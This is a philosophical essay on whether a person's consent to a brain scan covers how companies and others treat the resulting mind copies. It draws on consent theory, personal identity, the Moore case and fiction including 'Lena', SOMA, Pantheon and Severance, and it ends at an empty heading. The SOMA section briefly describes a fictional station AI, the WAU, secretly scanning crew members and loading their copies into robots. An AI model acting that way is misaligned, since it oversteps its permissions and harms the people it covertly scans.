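# Can an original person's consent license the use of their copies?

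## What consent does, and why copying complicates it

By consenting, a person makes it permissible for someone else to do what would otherwise wrong them. Most writing about consent assumes that the person who agrees is also the person who lives with the result. For example, the patient who signs a surgical consent form is the one who wakes up with the scar. Science fiction often separates these roles. In "Lena", *SOMA*, *Pantheon* and "White Christmas", someone copies a person's mind from a scan, and in the television series *Severance*, an employer divides its workers' memories between office and home. A mind that did not exist when the person agreed then bears most of the burden. Whether the agreement covers what others do to that mind depends partly on what consent can do and partly on who the new mind is.

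In a simple case, a woman signs a form on Monday permitting a company to scan her brain, run a copy of her mind on its computers, and set the copy to clerical work for as long as the company likes. On Tuesday a technician scans her brain, and she goes home with her fee. On Friday the company starts the copy, which remembers reading the form and lying down in the scanner, and expects to get up and go home. An employee explains what has happened and describes the work. The copy refuses, and the company shows it the signed form. The original woman has not withdrawn her consent, and she feels nothing of what happens to the copy.

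The case assumes that the copy is conscious, so it can be bored or in pain and can want to stop. Without that assumption, the problem mostly disappears. The company would be running a very detailed record of the woman, and the refusal on Friday would be output that didn't express anyone's wishes. The company could wrong only the woman and other people, such as customers who mistook the program for her.

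### Consent as a waiver

Dougherty writes in *Consent* that permissive consent "releases people from duties". These duties are owed to particular people. A surgeon owes each person a duty not to cut into that person's body, and a patient who agrees to an operation releases the surgeon from the duty owed to that patient. Consent in this sense is a waiver. The patient gives up a claim against the surgeon, so an operation that would have wronged the patient no longer does. According to *The Scope of Consent*, a reference entry, the patient keeps the right to bodily integrity and makes a limited exception to it, allowing some people to do some things. The waiver does not settle whether the operation is right overall, since the surgeon may have promised the operating theatre to another patient.

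In the standard form of consent described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, A consents to B's doing something *on A*. Copying complicates this because something done to A's copy may not be done on A. If the copy is someone else, A's consent would not ordinarily cover it, just as A can let a neighbour into A's house but not into C's. Parents are an exception, because they can permit medical treatment for their own young children, though not for anyone else's. Some people have thought of copies as a kind of offspring, so the exception might extend to them.

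*The Scope of Consent* also separates the content of an act of consent from its normative scope, meaning the acts it actually makes permissible. Suppose two people own something jointly and either may sell it. One sells it without telling the other, who then gives a friend permission to use it. The permission is clear but has no effect, because the person who gave it no longer had the power to do so. Similarly, Monday's form might describe the copy's work in detail and still permit none of it, if the woman never had the power to waive the claims that restrict the company.

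### The conditions on a valid waiver

Even when signed consent covers only the signer's own claims, it is not always valid. A patient consenting to an operation, for example, must be competent, and competence varies with the decision. Someone with dementia may be able to decide whether to let a neighbour in but not whether to have major surgery.

The patient also needs information, though nobody can have all of it. A patient who agrees to a blood test has permitted it even without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would. Under either of the last two, the company should tell the woman on Monday that someone with her memories will wake up at work and may be horrified. It is less clear that she could grasp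 this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "transformative" experiences, which change a person's knowledge or values so much that the person cannot grasp them beforehand. Waking up as a copy seems to be an extreme example. Some philosophers think consent to a transformative experience is still valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand it.

Consent must also be voluntary. If someone accepts a haircut under duress, their consent doesn't release the hairdresser from the duty not to cut their hair (Dougherty 2019). The woman's fee is different, because offering money is not a threat. Bioethics practitioners worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds judgement, but philosophers who have examined the idea tend to think this happens less often than practitioners fear.

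Consent also has a limited scope. A patient who consents to surgery on an ear has not consented to surgery on a leg, or to surgery by a different surgeon. Time matters too, though it is hard to say exactly how. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of someone who eagerly agrees to a kiss, but the other person leaves and comes back twenty years later to claim it. A permission can be vague and still be valid. People who give tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for medical research, can agree to studies that nobody has yet designed, and their agreement still excludes selling their data or passing it to the police. So the phrase "clerical work for as long as the company likes" may permit a great deal, but it would not permit the company to use the copy for experiments on pain.

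Finally, a patient can normally revoke consent. If a competent adult agrees to an operation several times and then says no, it is impermissible to operate. Research participants also have a specific right to withdraw at any point. Whether people can sign away the right to revoke is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the right not to be in a clinical trial one cannot leave may be inalienable, like the right not to become a slave.

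The timeline differs most from surgery in who can revoke consent. In surgery, only the patient could revoke it, but on Friday both the original and the copy are candidates. If only the original can revoke consent, she can free the copy with a phone call, and the copy can only hope that she does. If the copy can revoke it, the company loses its worker within minutes of starting it, so the consent the original signed on Monday gives the company very little.

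### Why the original's consent is necessary, and why it may not be enough

The woman has good grounds to object if the company copies her without asking. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (Young, 2026) develops these grounds from episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which crew members make interactive simulations of real people. In one storyline, the engineer Geordi La Forge uses the ship's computer to simulate another engineer, Leah Brahms, to help with a technical problem, and becomes attached to the simulation. The real Brahms later finds the program and is angry. La Forge had legitimate access to her professional records, but Young argues that permission to know about a person does not include permission to create a simulation of them.

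Brahms has familiar interests in privacy, in her likeness, and in not having invented conduct attributed to her. Young adds an interest in deciding whether others may use her identity to make something they can talk to. On this view, even a simulation that its maker runs once in private and deletes immediately, without the person ever knowing, can infringe a claim, though perhaps only weakly. Young calls the claim presumptive, so satire, research and other competing interests could outweigh it, and holds that authorization should not count as unlimited or irrevocable. More would be at stake with a full copy of a mind, since it would carry every secret the original had on the day of the scan.

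All of this supports the conclusion that the company needs the original's consent, but it doesn't show that her consent is enough. A conscious copy has its own interests in avoiding pain, in not working without end, and in having some say over whether the company pauses, duplicates or deletes it. A company that steals a scan and starts a copy from it has wronged the original, even if the copy happens to enjoy the work. If the original gave valid consent but the copy is unwilling, the company may not have wronged the original, but her consent does not weaken the copy's complaint.

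A rule that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed in 2024 shows what happens when only the original is thought to have interests. Their subject is "digital duplicates", partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people, such as a chatbot that researchers built, with Daniel Dennett's agreement, to write like him. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, break the rule, which its inventors call the minimally viable permissibility principle, into five parts. Making and using a duplicate is permissible if:

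- there is informed consent to its creation and ongoing use;
- it has at least some minimal positive value;
- third parties know that they are dealing with a duplicate;
- someone takes appropriate steps against harms and risks;
- nothing about the situation calls for the real person to be present.

The consent condition is strict. Danaher and Nyholm want the original to know who is making the duplicate and why, to be able to inspect and veto it before release, to consent again when the use changes, and to keep the right to withdraw. Suppose the woman has all of this, and that the clerical work is useful, the customers know who is answering their letters, the servers are secure, and nobody needs her in person. The principle, read naturally, then permits the company to go ahead on Friday, even though the copy still refuses.

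The harms that Danaher and Nyholm list, including identity theft, defamation and the erosion of trust, fall on the original, on other people or on society, although one could stretch the condition about harm to cover the copy. They count it as a benefit that duplicates could take over boring, dangerous or unpleasant tasks, though they note that this depends on some separation between duplicate and original. They also say a biological duplicate would be easier to control than a digital one, since one could lock it in a cell or even kill it. None of this is callous when the duplicate is a chatbot, and they think present duplicates are unlikely to experience anything. They suggest that the principle might need little change if duplicates became more complete, but it would need considerable change if that also made them conscious.

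Later writers have amended it, mostly in other places. Kozlovski and Makhortykh, who apply it to recreations of Holocaust survivors, suspect that "minimal" value is too low a bar given AI's harm to the environment and workers. They also suggest that duplication, like slavery, may be something nobody can truly consent to. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, adds enforceable legal rights. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest revision, proposing a two-tier framework of harm and proportionality, with "information permission" as one of its supporting values. Nyholm is one of its 23 authors. The risks named in its summary are loss of privacy, misrepresentation, manipulation and the erosion of authentic relationships, which are still risks to the person simulated and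 to the people around the simulation.

### Whether the copy is the person who signed

If the copy is the woman who signed the waiver on Monday, she waived her own claims, and her refusal on Friday is a change of mind. Otherwise, the company has a waiver from someone else, not from the copy.

*Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. The textbook chapter *Personal Identity* gives the example of two new dimes, which are alike in every way that matters but are still two dimes. Even if the copy's mind on Friday perfectly matches the woman's mind on Tuesday, that alone does not show that they are one person.

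A *criterion of identity* is an account of what it takes for a person to continue existing. On psychological criteria, a later being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs and character in the right way. On bodily criteria, it must have your body or be the same living organism as you. Philosophers who accept a psychological criterion disagree about whether copying the contents of a brain counts as the right way.

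In *fission*, one person has two successors at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a version in which surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different empty head, and the recipients, Lefty and Righty, both seem to remember your life. You cannot be numerically identical with both, because Lefty and Righty would then be one person rather than two.

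The *rule against branching* is the most common fix for the psychological criterion. Under this rule, a later being is you only if it is the only being at that time who is psychologically continuous with you. So neither Lefty nor Righty is you, although either would have been if the other half of the brain had not survived.

### Copying and splitting

Copying leaves two minds that don't share a body. The woman can sleep, travel or die while the copy works, and nothing that happens to the copy will hurt her. Splitting, the procedure in *Severance*, puts two alternating streams of memory and experience into one body. Whether that makes two people is contested. Some philosophers have argued that two people share one organism after surgeons cut the main connections between the halves of a brain, and others have said the same of multiple personality.

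The bodily and psychological criteria tend to give opposite answers here. A copy has all of the original's memories but none of her body. A worker who arrives at the office with no memory of life outside has the whole body of the person who signed but hardly any of that person's memories. A bodily criterion therefore favours treating the worker as the person who signed, while a psychological criterion that relies on memory makes this doubtful.

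Splitting also changes what the signer has at stake. If a machine at work crushes the worker's hand, the signer goes home with the injury. So part of what the signer waived was a claim about their own body, even if someone else worked the hours and felt the pain at the moment of the accident.

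## Scans made by agreement in "Lena", SOMA, Pantheon and "White Christmas"

Four works of science fiction contain the best-known cases of people who agree to a scan. Their agreements range from taking a medical test to buying a household servant. The copy usually suffers as a result, but in the video game *SOMA* the person who agreed sometimes suffers instead.

### "Lena"

"Lena" (2021), by the British writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article from the future about MMAcevedo, the first brain scan that a computer can run as a working mind. Researchers at the University of New Mexico make the scan in August 2031 from Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology graduate who is eager to take part. They end the copy's first session because it asks them to, but nothing later in the article suggests that anyone honors such a request again.

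For the next eighteen years Acevedo seems to have considerable control. Researchers make more than 80 duplicates of the scan for other institutions, each time with permission from Acevedo or, from 2043, from a legal body he founded to manage the rights. In 2049 it becomes known that people are also sharing the scan widely and experimenting on it without permission. Acevedo tries to stop them, but American courts find in a series of rulings that he has no right to control how anyone uses the scan, and it becomes the most widely copied of all. Late in life he calls the upload a mistake and says he wants every copy deleted, but nobody has to comply. He dies in 2073. By the time of the article, his copies have lived through more than 152 billion years of subjective time.

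Almost none of that time was covered by anyone's consent, even on the most generous reading of what Acevedo agreed to. His roughly 80 permissions covered particular duplicates for particular institutions. They don't extend to someone running an unauthorised copy, who since the rulings hasn't needed permission anyway.

Acevedo's copy is popular because it is easy to work with. Most people scanned in later decades know what happens to scans, so their copies panic soon after waking, and users have to put them through coercive routines to get useful work from them. Acevedo's memories end before anyone had published a serious warning, so his copy wakes up excited. It asks how much time has passed and which experiment it is there for, and it would like to talk to the original. This good mood is evidence about the original's consent, whether or not it counts as consent itself. The copy is easy to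 work with because Acevedo agreed without information that would have frightened almost anyone a few years later.

The good mood also depends on lies. Users have found that the copy cooperates best if they tell it that it is the second quarter of 2033. If they give an earlier date, the quality of the simulation makes it suspicious, and if they give a much later one, it asks awkward questions about what has changed. Users normally tell it that the original is alive and well, because it becomes withdrawn and reluctant if it learns that he is dead. So when the copy agrees to a task, it is agreeing to help with the exciting early research it thinks is still going on.

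Acevedo's wish to delete every copy is hard to assess because it covers both running copies and stored files that nobody is running. Deleting a stored file only prevents future suffering, and it is difficult to see who could object. But by the end of the story, millions of copies are running at any given moment, and deletion would be something like death for them. Acevedo doesn't propose to ask them whether they want it. Some might, since the first copy asked to stop, but others might not.

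### Lena Forsén, Henrietta Lacks and John Moore

qntm has since written that the story isn't about uploading, and the title refers to something that really happened. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion of that remark on the community site MetaFilter, one reader traces the title to Lena Forsén, whose photograph engineers used for decades to test image-processing methods. Another reader thought immediately of Henrietta Lacks.

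Forsén was the centrefold of *Playboy* in November 1972. Engineers at the University of Southern California scanned the picture, and it spread through journals, books and conference papers until it was the field's standard test image. According to the University of Basel's *Lenna (aka Lena Söderberg)*, a joke staff profile for the picture, *Playboy* learned only in 1991 that researchers had used it thousands of times without permission. The magazine then authorised its use for education and research. According to The Jargon File's *lenna*, Forsén did not know of her fame for about 25 years, and she met her admirers at a computer graphics conference in 1997. In the documentary *Losing Lena* (2019) she said it was time she retired from tech, and in 2024 the IEEE Computer Society stopped accepting papers that used the picture.

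Forsén had agreed only to appear in a magazine. Nineteen years later, the magazine, which held the copyright, gave permission for the photograph to be used in research. Acevedo starts out with far more control than she ever had and ends up with about as little. Unlike Acevedo's scan, a photograph feels nothing, so Forsén is the only person with a complaint about how engineers used it.

In 1951, a surgeon treating Henrietta Lacks for cervical cancer at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took a sample of her tumour for research without asking her. She died that October, but her cells kept multiplying in the laboratory, which no human cells had done before. Researchers around the world still grow them under the name HeLa. Her family found out in the 1970s. In 2023 her estate settled a lawsuit against Thermo Fisher Scientific, which had sold products made with the cells.

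Lacks's case resembles MMAcevedo's because part of a particular person afterwards became a laboratory standard, which was easy to copy and more useful the more people had it. On consent, though, Lacks is closer to some minor figures in "Lena", whom researchers scanned against their will and whose scans competed with Acevedo's in the 2040s.

The closest real court ruling is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (California Supreme Court, 1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. Moore consented to the operation, but Golde did not tell him that he planned to research the tissue and expected it to be valuable. For years afterwards Moore travelled from Seattle to give more samples, believing his treatment required it. Golde and a colleague developed a cell line from Moore's cells, and the university patented it.

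The court held that Moore could sue Golde for failing to disclose Golde's research and financial interests when seeking consent. But Moore could not sue for conversion, the wrongful taking of someone's property, because the court declined to find that he still owned the cells after they had left his body. The majority worried that a property claim would make researchers who later received a sample liable for a flawed consent they had no part in. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, arguing that a duty to disclose lets a patient refuse, but doesn't let him agree on condition that he shares in the proceeds.

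The fictional rulings leave Acevedo in roughly the same position as Moore. He might have a complaint against the first laboratory if it had hidden something from him, but he has none against a stranger who downloads the file. The worry about later users expressed by the majority in Moore's case makes some sense for cells, since nobody can tell from a flask whether the donor agreed, but much less for a copy, which can tell the later user that it wants to stop.

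### SOMA

*SOMA* (2015), a horror game by Frictional Games, contains several scans made under different agreements. The main character, Simon Jarrett, survives a car crash in 2015 with severe brain damage. As TheGamer recounts, doctors give him a few months to live, and he signs up for an experimental scan by a PhD student, David Munshi, who wants to run simulations on it to work out a treatment. According to the SOMA Wiki, Munshi assures Simon that the scan will be about as uncomfortable as "having your picture taken." The assurance is accurate about the discomfort but doesn't cover what might happen to the scan afterwards.

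The treatment fails. According to *Timeline of events in SOMA*, an unsigned chronology based on the game's logs and emails, Simon agrees before he dies to let Munshi keep the scan for future research, so that it can be of some use and a part of him can live on. This second permission is much broader than the first and resembles donating tissue to a biobank. Because the scan is one of the earliest, it spreads widely among medical professionals and students, who learn from it and experiment on it.

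If the scan is only a record, Simon's second permission probably covers all of this. But in 2104, 89 years after his death, the same scan wakes up as a frightened man in PATHOS-II, an underwater research station. The WAU, the artificial intelligence that maintains the station, has installed it in a crew member's corpse. The player controls this copy, whose last memory is of sitting down in Munshi's laboratory. Simon wanted a part of him to live on, and in a sense it has, but it would be absurd to read his words as permission for this, and he is no longer alive to object.

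The surface of the Earth is also dead, after a comet struck it in January 2103. The crew of PATHOS-II survived the impact but expected to live only months. Catherine Chun, an engineer in the crew, designed the ARK, a simulated world that would hold copies of the crew on a satellite launched into space. In the summer of 2103 she scanned about thirty people, including herself. Some were enthusiastic, such as Robin Bass, who thought it was "really important we do this". Ian Pedersen admitted it would at least be "something to do".

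The copies on the ARK wake up in a pleasant landscape with power for thousands of years, while the originals remain on the sea floor and experience none of it. One of the originals, Mark Sarang, believed that a person could go on living in the copy through what he called continuity, and he killed himself on the day of his scan. The timeline lists six more suicides among the people Catherine scanned, including Bass. According to With a Terrible Fate, a video game criticism site, the scans are copies rather than transfers, so it isn't obvious what the suicides could achieve.

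The station suspended the project after Sarang's death, then let it resume. In September, after another suicide, it halted the scanning indefinitely. So someone had the power to stop the project and used it because the originals were dying.

The WAU had meanwhile been secretly scanning crew members through the pilot seats they used to control machinery. The timeline suggests that it scanned Carl Semken during a repair job in January 2103, because he reported unusual nausea afterwards and the seat had recorded an electromagnetic spike. Semken had agreed to operate a machine, not to be scanned. The WAU loads its scans into robots that believe they are still human. A crew member who volunteered for the ARK had at least agreed to the existence of a copy, but a robot that woke up with that person's memories would hardly consider this a better reason for being trapped in a broken machine.

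Brandon Wan is one of the volunteers, and in his case it is the player who wrongs him. Simon and a copy of Catherine, who travels with him in a handheld tool, want to use a submarine but need a security code that Wan knew. They load his scan into a simulation and question it, as Gamepressure's *Theta station* describes. In *Stuck in Theta labs*, a player posting as Grey Dragon (2015) complained that Wan panicked at every attempt. The Escapist's *Keep continuity in SOMA to finish the Theta cipher puzzle* gives the solution, which is to simulate the room where Catherine scanned him and have her impersonate a crewmate, Alice, after listening to a recording of Alice's voice in his quarters. Wan then gives her the code.

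People deceive Acevedo's copy similarly when they tell it that the year is 2033. A copy's memories stop at the scan, so whoever controls its surroundings can convince it that hardly any time has passed and that it is still among friends. If the first attempt fails, they can start again from the same file, and the copy will not remember the failed attempt. Wan agreed to life in a simulated world, and that agreement can't sensibly be read to cover interrogation. The original Wan is dead by this point, so only the copy could complain, and it doesn't run long enough to find out what is happening.

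In Simon's own later scans, the Simon who agrees gains nothing. He is a copy of the man who died in 2015, but he is the original for any new scan. To reach the ARK he has to survive the pressure at the bottom of the Atlantic, so Catherine proposes putting him into a stronger suit, and he reluctantly agrees. A moment later he is in the new suit, looking at the old one, and realises with fury that there is still a living Simon inside it. Catherine explains that she can only copy a mind, never move it. Both Simons remember agreeing, but the player, as the copy, then decides whether to kill the other Simon or leave him to wake up in an abandoned station.

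Catherine had told Simon that a sort of coin toss would decide which body he woke up in. With a Terrible Fate infers that she is tricking him, because there will be two Simons whatever happens, one believing he won the toss and the other believing he lost. A Tampere University essay on the game's ending also treats the coin toss as a false belief. If so, Simon's consent fails by the ordinary standard for medical treatment, because Catherine misled him about what he stood to gain by agreeing.

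At the end of SOMA, Simon and Catherine scan themselves into the ARK just before it launches, and he finds himself in the same chair, with the ARK gone. Catherine says that they lost the coin toss. They argue until her chip fails, leaving him alone at the bottom of the sea. Ignorance is a weaker excuse this time, because he has already seen one scan leave somebody behind and Catherine has told him why. He still expects to be the one who gets away. This is some evidence that disclosure alone may not be enough for consent to a scan, even when the person has been through one before.

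The Simon on the ARK wakes up in sunlight. According to With a Terrible Fate, he is asked at a kiosk there whether he wants to go on living in the ARK or deactivate himself. Neither the copies in "Lena" nor Brandon Wan are asked this.

### Pantheon

In *Pantheon*, an animated series that began in 2022 and that Craig Silverstein adapted from short stories by Ken Liu, the scanner destroys the brain as it reads it. The original dies, so only the copy could later regret the decision and withdraw consent.

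In Pantheon, David Kim is terminally ill when he agrees to be scanned by the technology company Logorhythms. The company tells his family that the scan failed, but it worked, and the company has secretly put his uploaded mind to work. His teenage daughter Maddie later starts getting messages from a stranger online, who at first writes only in emoji and turns out to be her father.

David presumably agreed because he hoped to go on living and to be with his family. The company followed the agreement's literal terms but withheld what made it worth accepting. It also lied to his wife and daughter, which kept the two people most likely to object on his behalf from doing so.

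In Pantheon, Vinod Chanda, an engineer in India, never agrees to be scanned. His boss at a telecommunications company has him abducted, and Chanda is still conscious when the machine begins to cut into his brain. The company then makes his upload work in a simulated office until the upload realises what has happened and breaks free.

Because the scan is lethal, scanning Chanda is murder, while scanning David, a dying volunteer, is at least arguably a last attempt at treatment. Once the uploads are running, their situations are much harder to tell apart. Each does secret work for a company that never asked him about it, and neither has an agreed way to leave. It would be strange if David had a weaker claim to be released than Chanda because he had once volunteered for something else. His consent justified at most the scan, so Logorhythms would need another justification for the work.

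### "White Christmas"

In one story from "White Christmas", a 2014 special of Charlie Brooker's television series *Black Mirror*, a wealthy woman named Greta knows that her copy will be put to work, because she is paying for it to run her house exactly to her taste. A small device called a "cookie" spends a week under her skin copying her mind. Surgeons then remove it, and a technician, Matt, installs it in an egg-shaped gadget that controls her home.

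The copy wakes up believing that she is Greta and that something has gone wrong with the operation. Matt explains that she is a copy and that her job is to manage Greta's heating, diary and toast. She refuses. He breaks her will by speeding up her time, so that she spends months alone with nothing to do while only a few moments pass for him. Afterwards she is desperate for something to do, and the real Greta comes home to toast made just as she likes it.

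The excuses in the other works don't apply very well to Greta. Acevedo could not have known what people would do with his scan, and David Kim's employers deceived his family, but Greta gets what she ordered. The episode leaves open how much she knows about Matt's methods, but she must know that something will be running her house, and she chose a copy of herself because it would already know her preferences. She also keeps all the benefit, while she only pays a fee and has a minor operation.

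Perhaps she thinks that the copy is not conscious. Matt takes this view when he tells the story to another man, Joe, in a remote cabin. Joe is appalled, and Matt answers that the copy was only code. Joe turns out to be a copy too. The police have taken a cookie from the real Joe, who is in custody and has refused to speak, and they built the simulated cabin to get a confession. Matt gets the confession, and the police use it against the original. An officer then leaves the copy running over Christmas at a thousand years a minute.

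Joe's case resembles Brandon Wan's, since in both someone gets a secret out of a copy by controlling what it sees. But the original Joe is alive, and he suffers the consequences too. He had kept silent, but his copy revealed the secret without knowing it was talking to the police.

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Who agreed, and to what | What happened next | Who bore the cost | Who could stop it |
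|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acevedo, "Lena" | The original, to research and to each of 80-odd duplicates | Strangers copied and ran the scan without asking | The copies; the original lost control | The first laboratory, once, at the copy's request; later, only whoever was running a copy |
| Simon's first scan, *SOMA* | The original, to treatment and then to future research | The scan spread, and the WAU woke it 89 years later | The copy | Nobody by then; the original was dead |
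| ARK crew, *SOMA* | The originals, to copies in a simulated world | Several originals killed themselves | Mostly the originals | The station, which halted the scanning |
| Wan, *SOMA* | The original, to the ARK only | Catherine and Simon tricked the copy into giving up a code | The copy | Catherine and Simon |
| Simon's later scans, *SOMA* | The Simon in the chair, who expected to move | A copy went on without him | The one who agreed | Simon, by refusing; nobody afterwards |
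| David Kim, *Pantheon* | The original, to a scan that might let him survive | Logorhythms put the upload to secret work | The upload and his family | Logorhythms |
| Chanda, *Pantheon* | Nobody | His employer killed him and put the upload to work | The original and the upload | His employer, until the upload broke free |
| Greta, "White Christmas" | The original, to a copy that would run her house | Matt coerced the copy into working | The copy | Greta or Matt |
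| Joe, "White Christmas" | Nobody | Matt tricked the copy into confessing | The original and the copy | The police |

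## Severance and the worker who never signed

In *Severance*, a television series that Dan Erickson created for Apple TV, a company called Lumon Industries puts a chip in an employee's brain rather than scanning it. The employee then has one set of memories for the office and another for everywhere else. Characters call the self who goes home the "outie" and the self who exists only at work the "innie". The outie agrees to the operation and spends the pay, while the innie does the work without being asked first.

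By December 2026, two seasons of *Severance* had come out, in 2022 and 2025. Foster (2026), in *Patricia Arquette says Severance season 3 started filming July 27*, reported that Apple had not set a release date for the third. The actor Adam Scott confirmed in August that filming was under way, according to SuperHeroHype's *Adam Scott Has Amazing News for Severance Fans After That Long Wait* (2026). The story so far ends with "Cold Harbor", the second-season finale.

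### What the chip takes away

The series opens with a woman, known at work as Helly R., waking up on a conference table while a voice from a small speaker asks her five questions. She can't give her name, the state where she was born or the colour of her mother's eyes, but she can name a state and picks Delaware. The questioner then tells her that she has a perfect score, according to Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 1* (2022).

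The philosopher Nicholas Kreuder (2022), in *"Severance," Identity and Work*, describes this as keeping factual memories and losing autobiographical ones. Helly still speaks English, reads, and can learn to use the office computers. She also keeps her temperament. TV Obsessive, a criticism site, finds the same wilfulness in Helly and her outie, each of whom refuses to give way to the other.

When a worker takes the lift down to the severed floor, the innie takes over, and on the way up the outie returns. An outie who doesn't want to switch can stay at home, but an innie who leaves the floor loses consciousness and comes to at the start of the next shift as if no time had passed. Lumon can also wake an innie away from the floor, using the Overtime Contingency. In the first season the floor manager, Milchick, uses it to wake the innie of a worker called Dylan at home to find out where Dylan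 has hidden a card.

### From the recorded statement to the refusal

On her first day, Helly watches a video that her outie recorded about two hours earlier. In it, her outie says she freely agrees to have her work memories surgically separated from her personal ones. She accepts that she won't be able to recall her outside life while she is on the severed floor, or her work after she leaves, and that the change is irreversible.

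Almost all of this concerns memory. The statement doesn't mention hours, punishments or how to stop, so on an ordinary reading it permits the operation and very little of what Lumon later does to Helly. It also describes access to memories as depending on place, which doesn't fit the Overtime Contingency. And it is wrong that severance is irreversible. Petey, who ran Helly's department until just before she arrived, has had his two sets of memories rejoined through a process called reintegration. He dies soon afterwards, and Lumon's board never acknowledges that reintegration exists.

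Helly demands to leave, which Lumon's training manual allows after the third demand. Her new supervisor, Mark S., takes her to a stairwell door. She goes through it several times, and each time she finds herself walking back in. Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 2* (2022) describes the same minutes from the other side of the door, where her outie keeps appearing in the stairwell and Milchick keeps sending her back. The outie guesses that Helly doesn't want to be in there, and Milchick replies that Helly is learning that she does. So within hours of signing, the outie has evidence of a refusal, which the company explains away.

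Mark then tells Helly that whenever she finds herself at work, it is because she chose to come back, which is true only if her outie's choices are also hers.

An innie can submit a resignation request, but the outie decides, and Mark and Dylan agree that outies almost always say no. Mark adds that quitting would in effect kill Helly, since she exists only at Lumon. Helly can't see why that should make her want to stay. She tries to smuggle out a note reading "I quit", but detectors in the lift pick up the writing and set off an alarm. After she resists further, Milchick makes her read an apology aloud 1,072 times. Then she puts her fingers under the blade of a paper cutter and threatens to cut off four of them unless the managers let her film a message to her outie.

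Helly's employers let her send her outie a message on a disc. She steps into the lift with it and steps out a moment later with the reply. Her outie says she has already turned down one request, then adds: "I am a person. You are not. I make the decisions." She threatens that if Helly ever harms her fingers, she will keep Helly alive long enough to regret it. Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 4* (2022) and the timestamped quotations in Severance Wiki's *The You You Are* give the same wording. Helly later tries to hang herself in the lift. She survives, and her outie sends her back to work. Post45's *Unsevered Is Not a Word* (2024), a critical essay on the series, argues that her story shows how hollow the "choice" to go to work can be.

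The outie turns out to be Helena Eagan, whose family runs Lumon. In a promotional video, she says she couldn't ask employees to do something she wouldn't do herself. Her innie's resignation would embarrass the family just as it tries to sell severance to the public, which gives Helena a reason to refuse it that an ordinary employee would not have.

Helena's reply doesn't fit the statement she recorded, in which she speaks of her own memories, work life and personal life, as if Helly were simply Helena at the office. If she is, Helena's consent covers Helly, but Helly's refusal is also Helena's, and it came after the consent. Michigan Public's *The 'Severance' finale asks* (2025) criticizes the series for rarely considering that a severed worker may be one troubled person whom Lumon has deluded into feeling like two.

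In her reply, by contrast, Helena treats Helly as nobody at all. If that is right, Helly has no claims that anyone needs to waive, and the recorded consent has no bearing on how Lumon treats her. But this is hard to square with Helena's threat, which would be pointless unless Helly could understand it, dread it and leave the paper cutter alone. The remaining possibility is that Helly is a different person from Helena, as John Locke's view of two minds taking turns in one body would suggest. In that case, Helena has waived only her own claims.

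Other characters defend the arrangement better than Helena does. When an activist in the street calls severance forced labour, Mark's outie asks whether the activist is a captive too, since his past self walked him to that corner. Everyone lives with decisions an earlier self made, but the activist remembers why he came, presumably still cares about the cause, and can go home. Kreuder gives a more careful defence, that severance is a condition of employment, like a uniform, and that nobody should interfere with a choice that affects only the chooser. He rejects it because the operation arguably creates a new person, who is also affected by the choice.

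### Childbirth, Gemma and Burt

In the first season, Mark's sister Devon meets another pregnant woman, Gabby, at a birthing retreat. When they run into each other later, Gabby doesn't recognize her. Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 6* (2022) adds that Gabby's husband is a state senator who supports severance. The show implies that Gabby had an innie give birth for her, and the second season confirms that the retreat has a cabin where severed people turn into their innies.

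An innie who wakes up in labour is worse off than Helly, who has colleagues and whose outie could resign at any time. The innie can't sensibly ask to stop, and when the labour is over, the outie goes home with the baby. Severance gives the pain to a self who will experience little else, whereas an epidural would reduce it. Some sedatives already leave patients awake during a procedure and erase their memory of it, and anyone who thinks a person is simply a living human body will see little difference between that and severed labour.

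Mark believes that his wife, Gemma, died in a car accident, and he took the job at Lumon to escape his grief. Lumon is actually holding her on a floor below his. Each room there wakes a different innie, who exists for one unpleasant experience, such as a dental appointment or turbulence on a flight. Gemma visits several rooms a day, and a doctor then asks about any feelings she has brought back. "Cold Harbor" explains that Mark's innie has unknowingly been creating these innies, one with each file he completes. After the last one, Lumon plans to remove her chip, which will kill her.

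The series hasn't explained how Gemma got there, so she may have agreed to something at the start. That agreement would matter little now, because she wants to leave. She knocks the doctor out, takes his key card and finds a lift, but as it reaches the floor above she turns into Ms Casey, the innie who works there as a counsellor. Ms Casey doesn't know that she is escaping, and when Milchick politely steers her back into the lift, she goes. Severance usually stops an innie from leaving, but here it stops the outie, because taking the lift turns Gemma into Ms Casey, who has no wish to leave.

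Burt, who runs another department at Lumon, has the kindest motive for being severed. In "Attila", a second-season episode, he and his husband Fields explain it over dinner. Their pastor had preached that innies have souls of their own, which God can judge separately. Burt expected to go to hell for things he had done, and hoped that an innocent innie might go to heaven and be with Fields there. Later events suggest that Burt has a longer history with Lumon than he admits, so this may not be the whole truth.

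If Burt's story is true, he takes his innie more seriously than Helena takes hers, since he thinks the innie has a soul. But his plan has a flaw. The innie can escape Burt's punishment only if he is a different person from Burt, and then it is unclear why he would want to spend eternity with Burt's husband, Fields. The innie has never met Fields and is in love with Irving, who works with Mark and Helly.

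When Burt retires after nearly seven years, his innie stops existing. Coyne, in *Work-life imbalance*, transcribes the video that his outie sends to the retirement party. The outie says he hopes the years were good but doesn't know what they were like. He comes home "tired, but fulfilled", and concludes that he must like his colleagues very much. His speech is warm, though he is ending the life of a man he knows nothing about. Irving, watching, thinks they are killing Burt.

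### Mark bargains with himself

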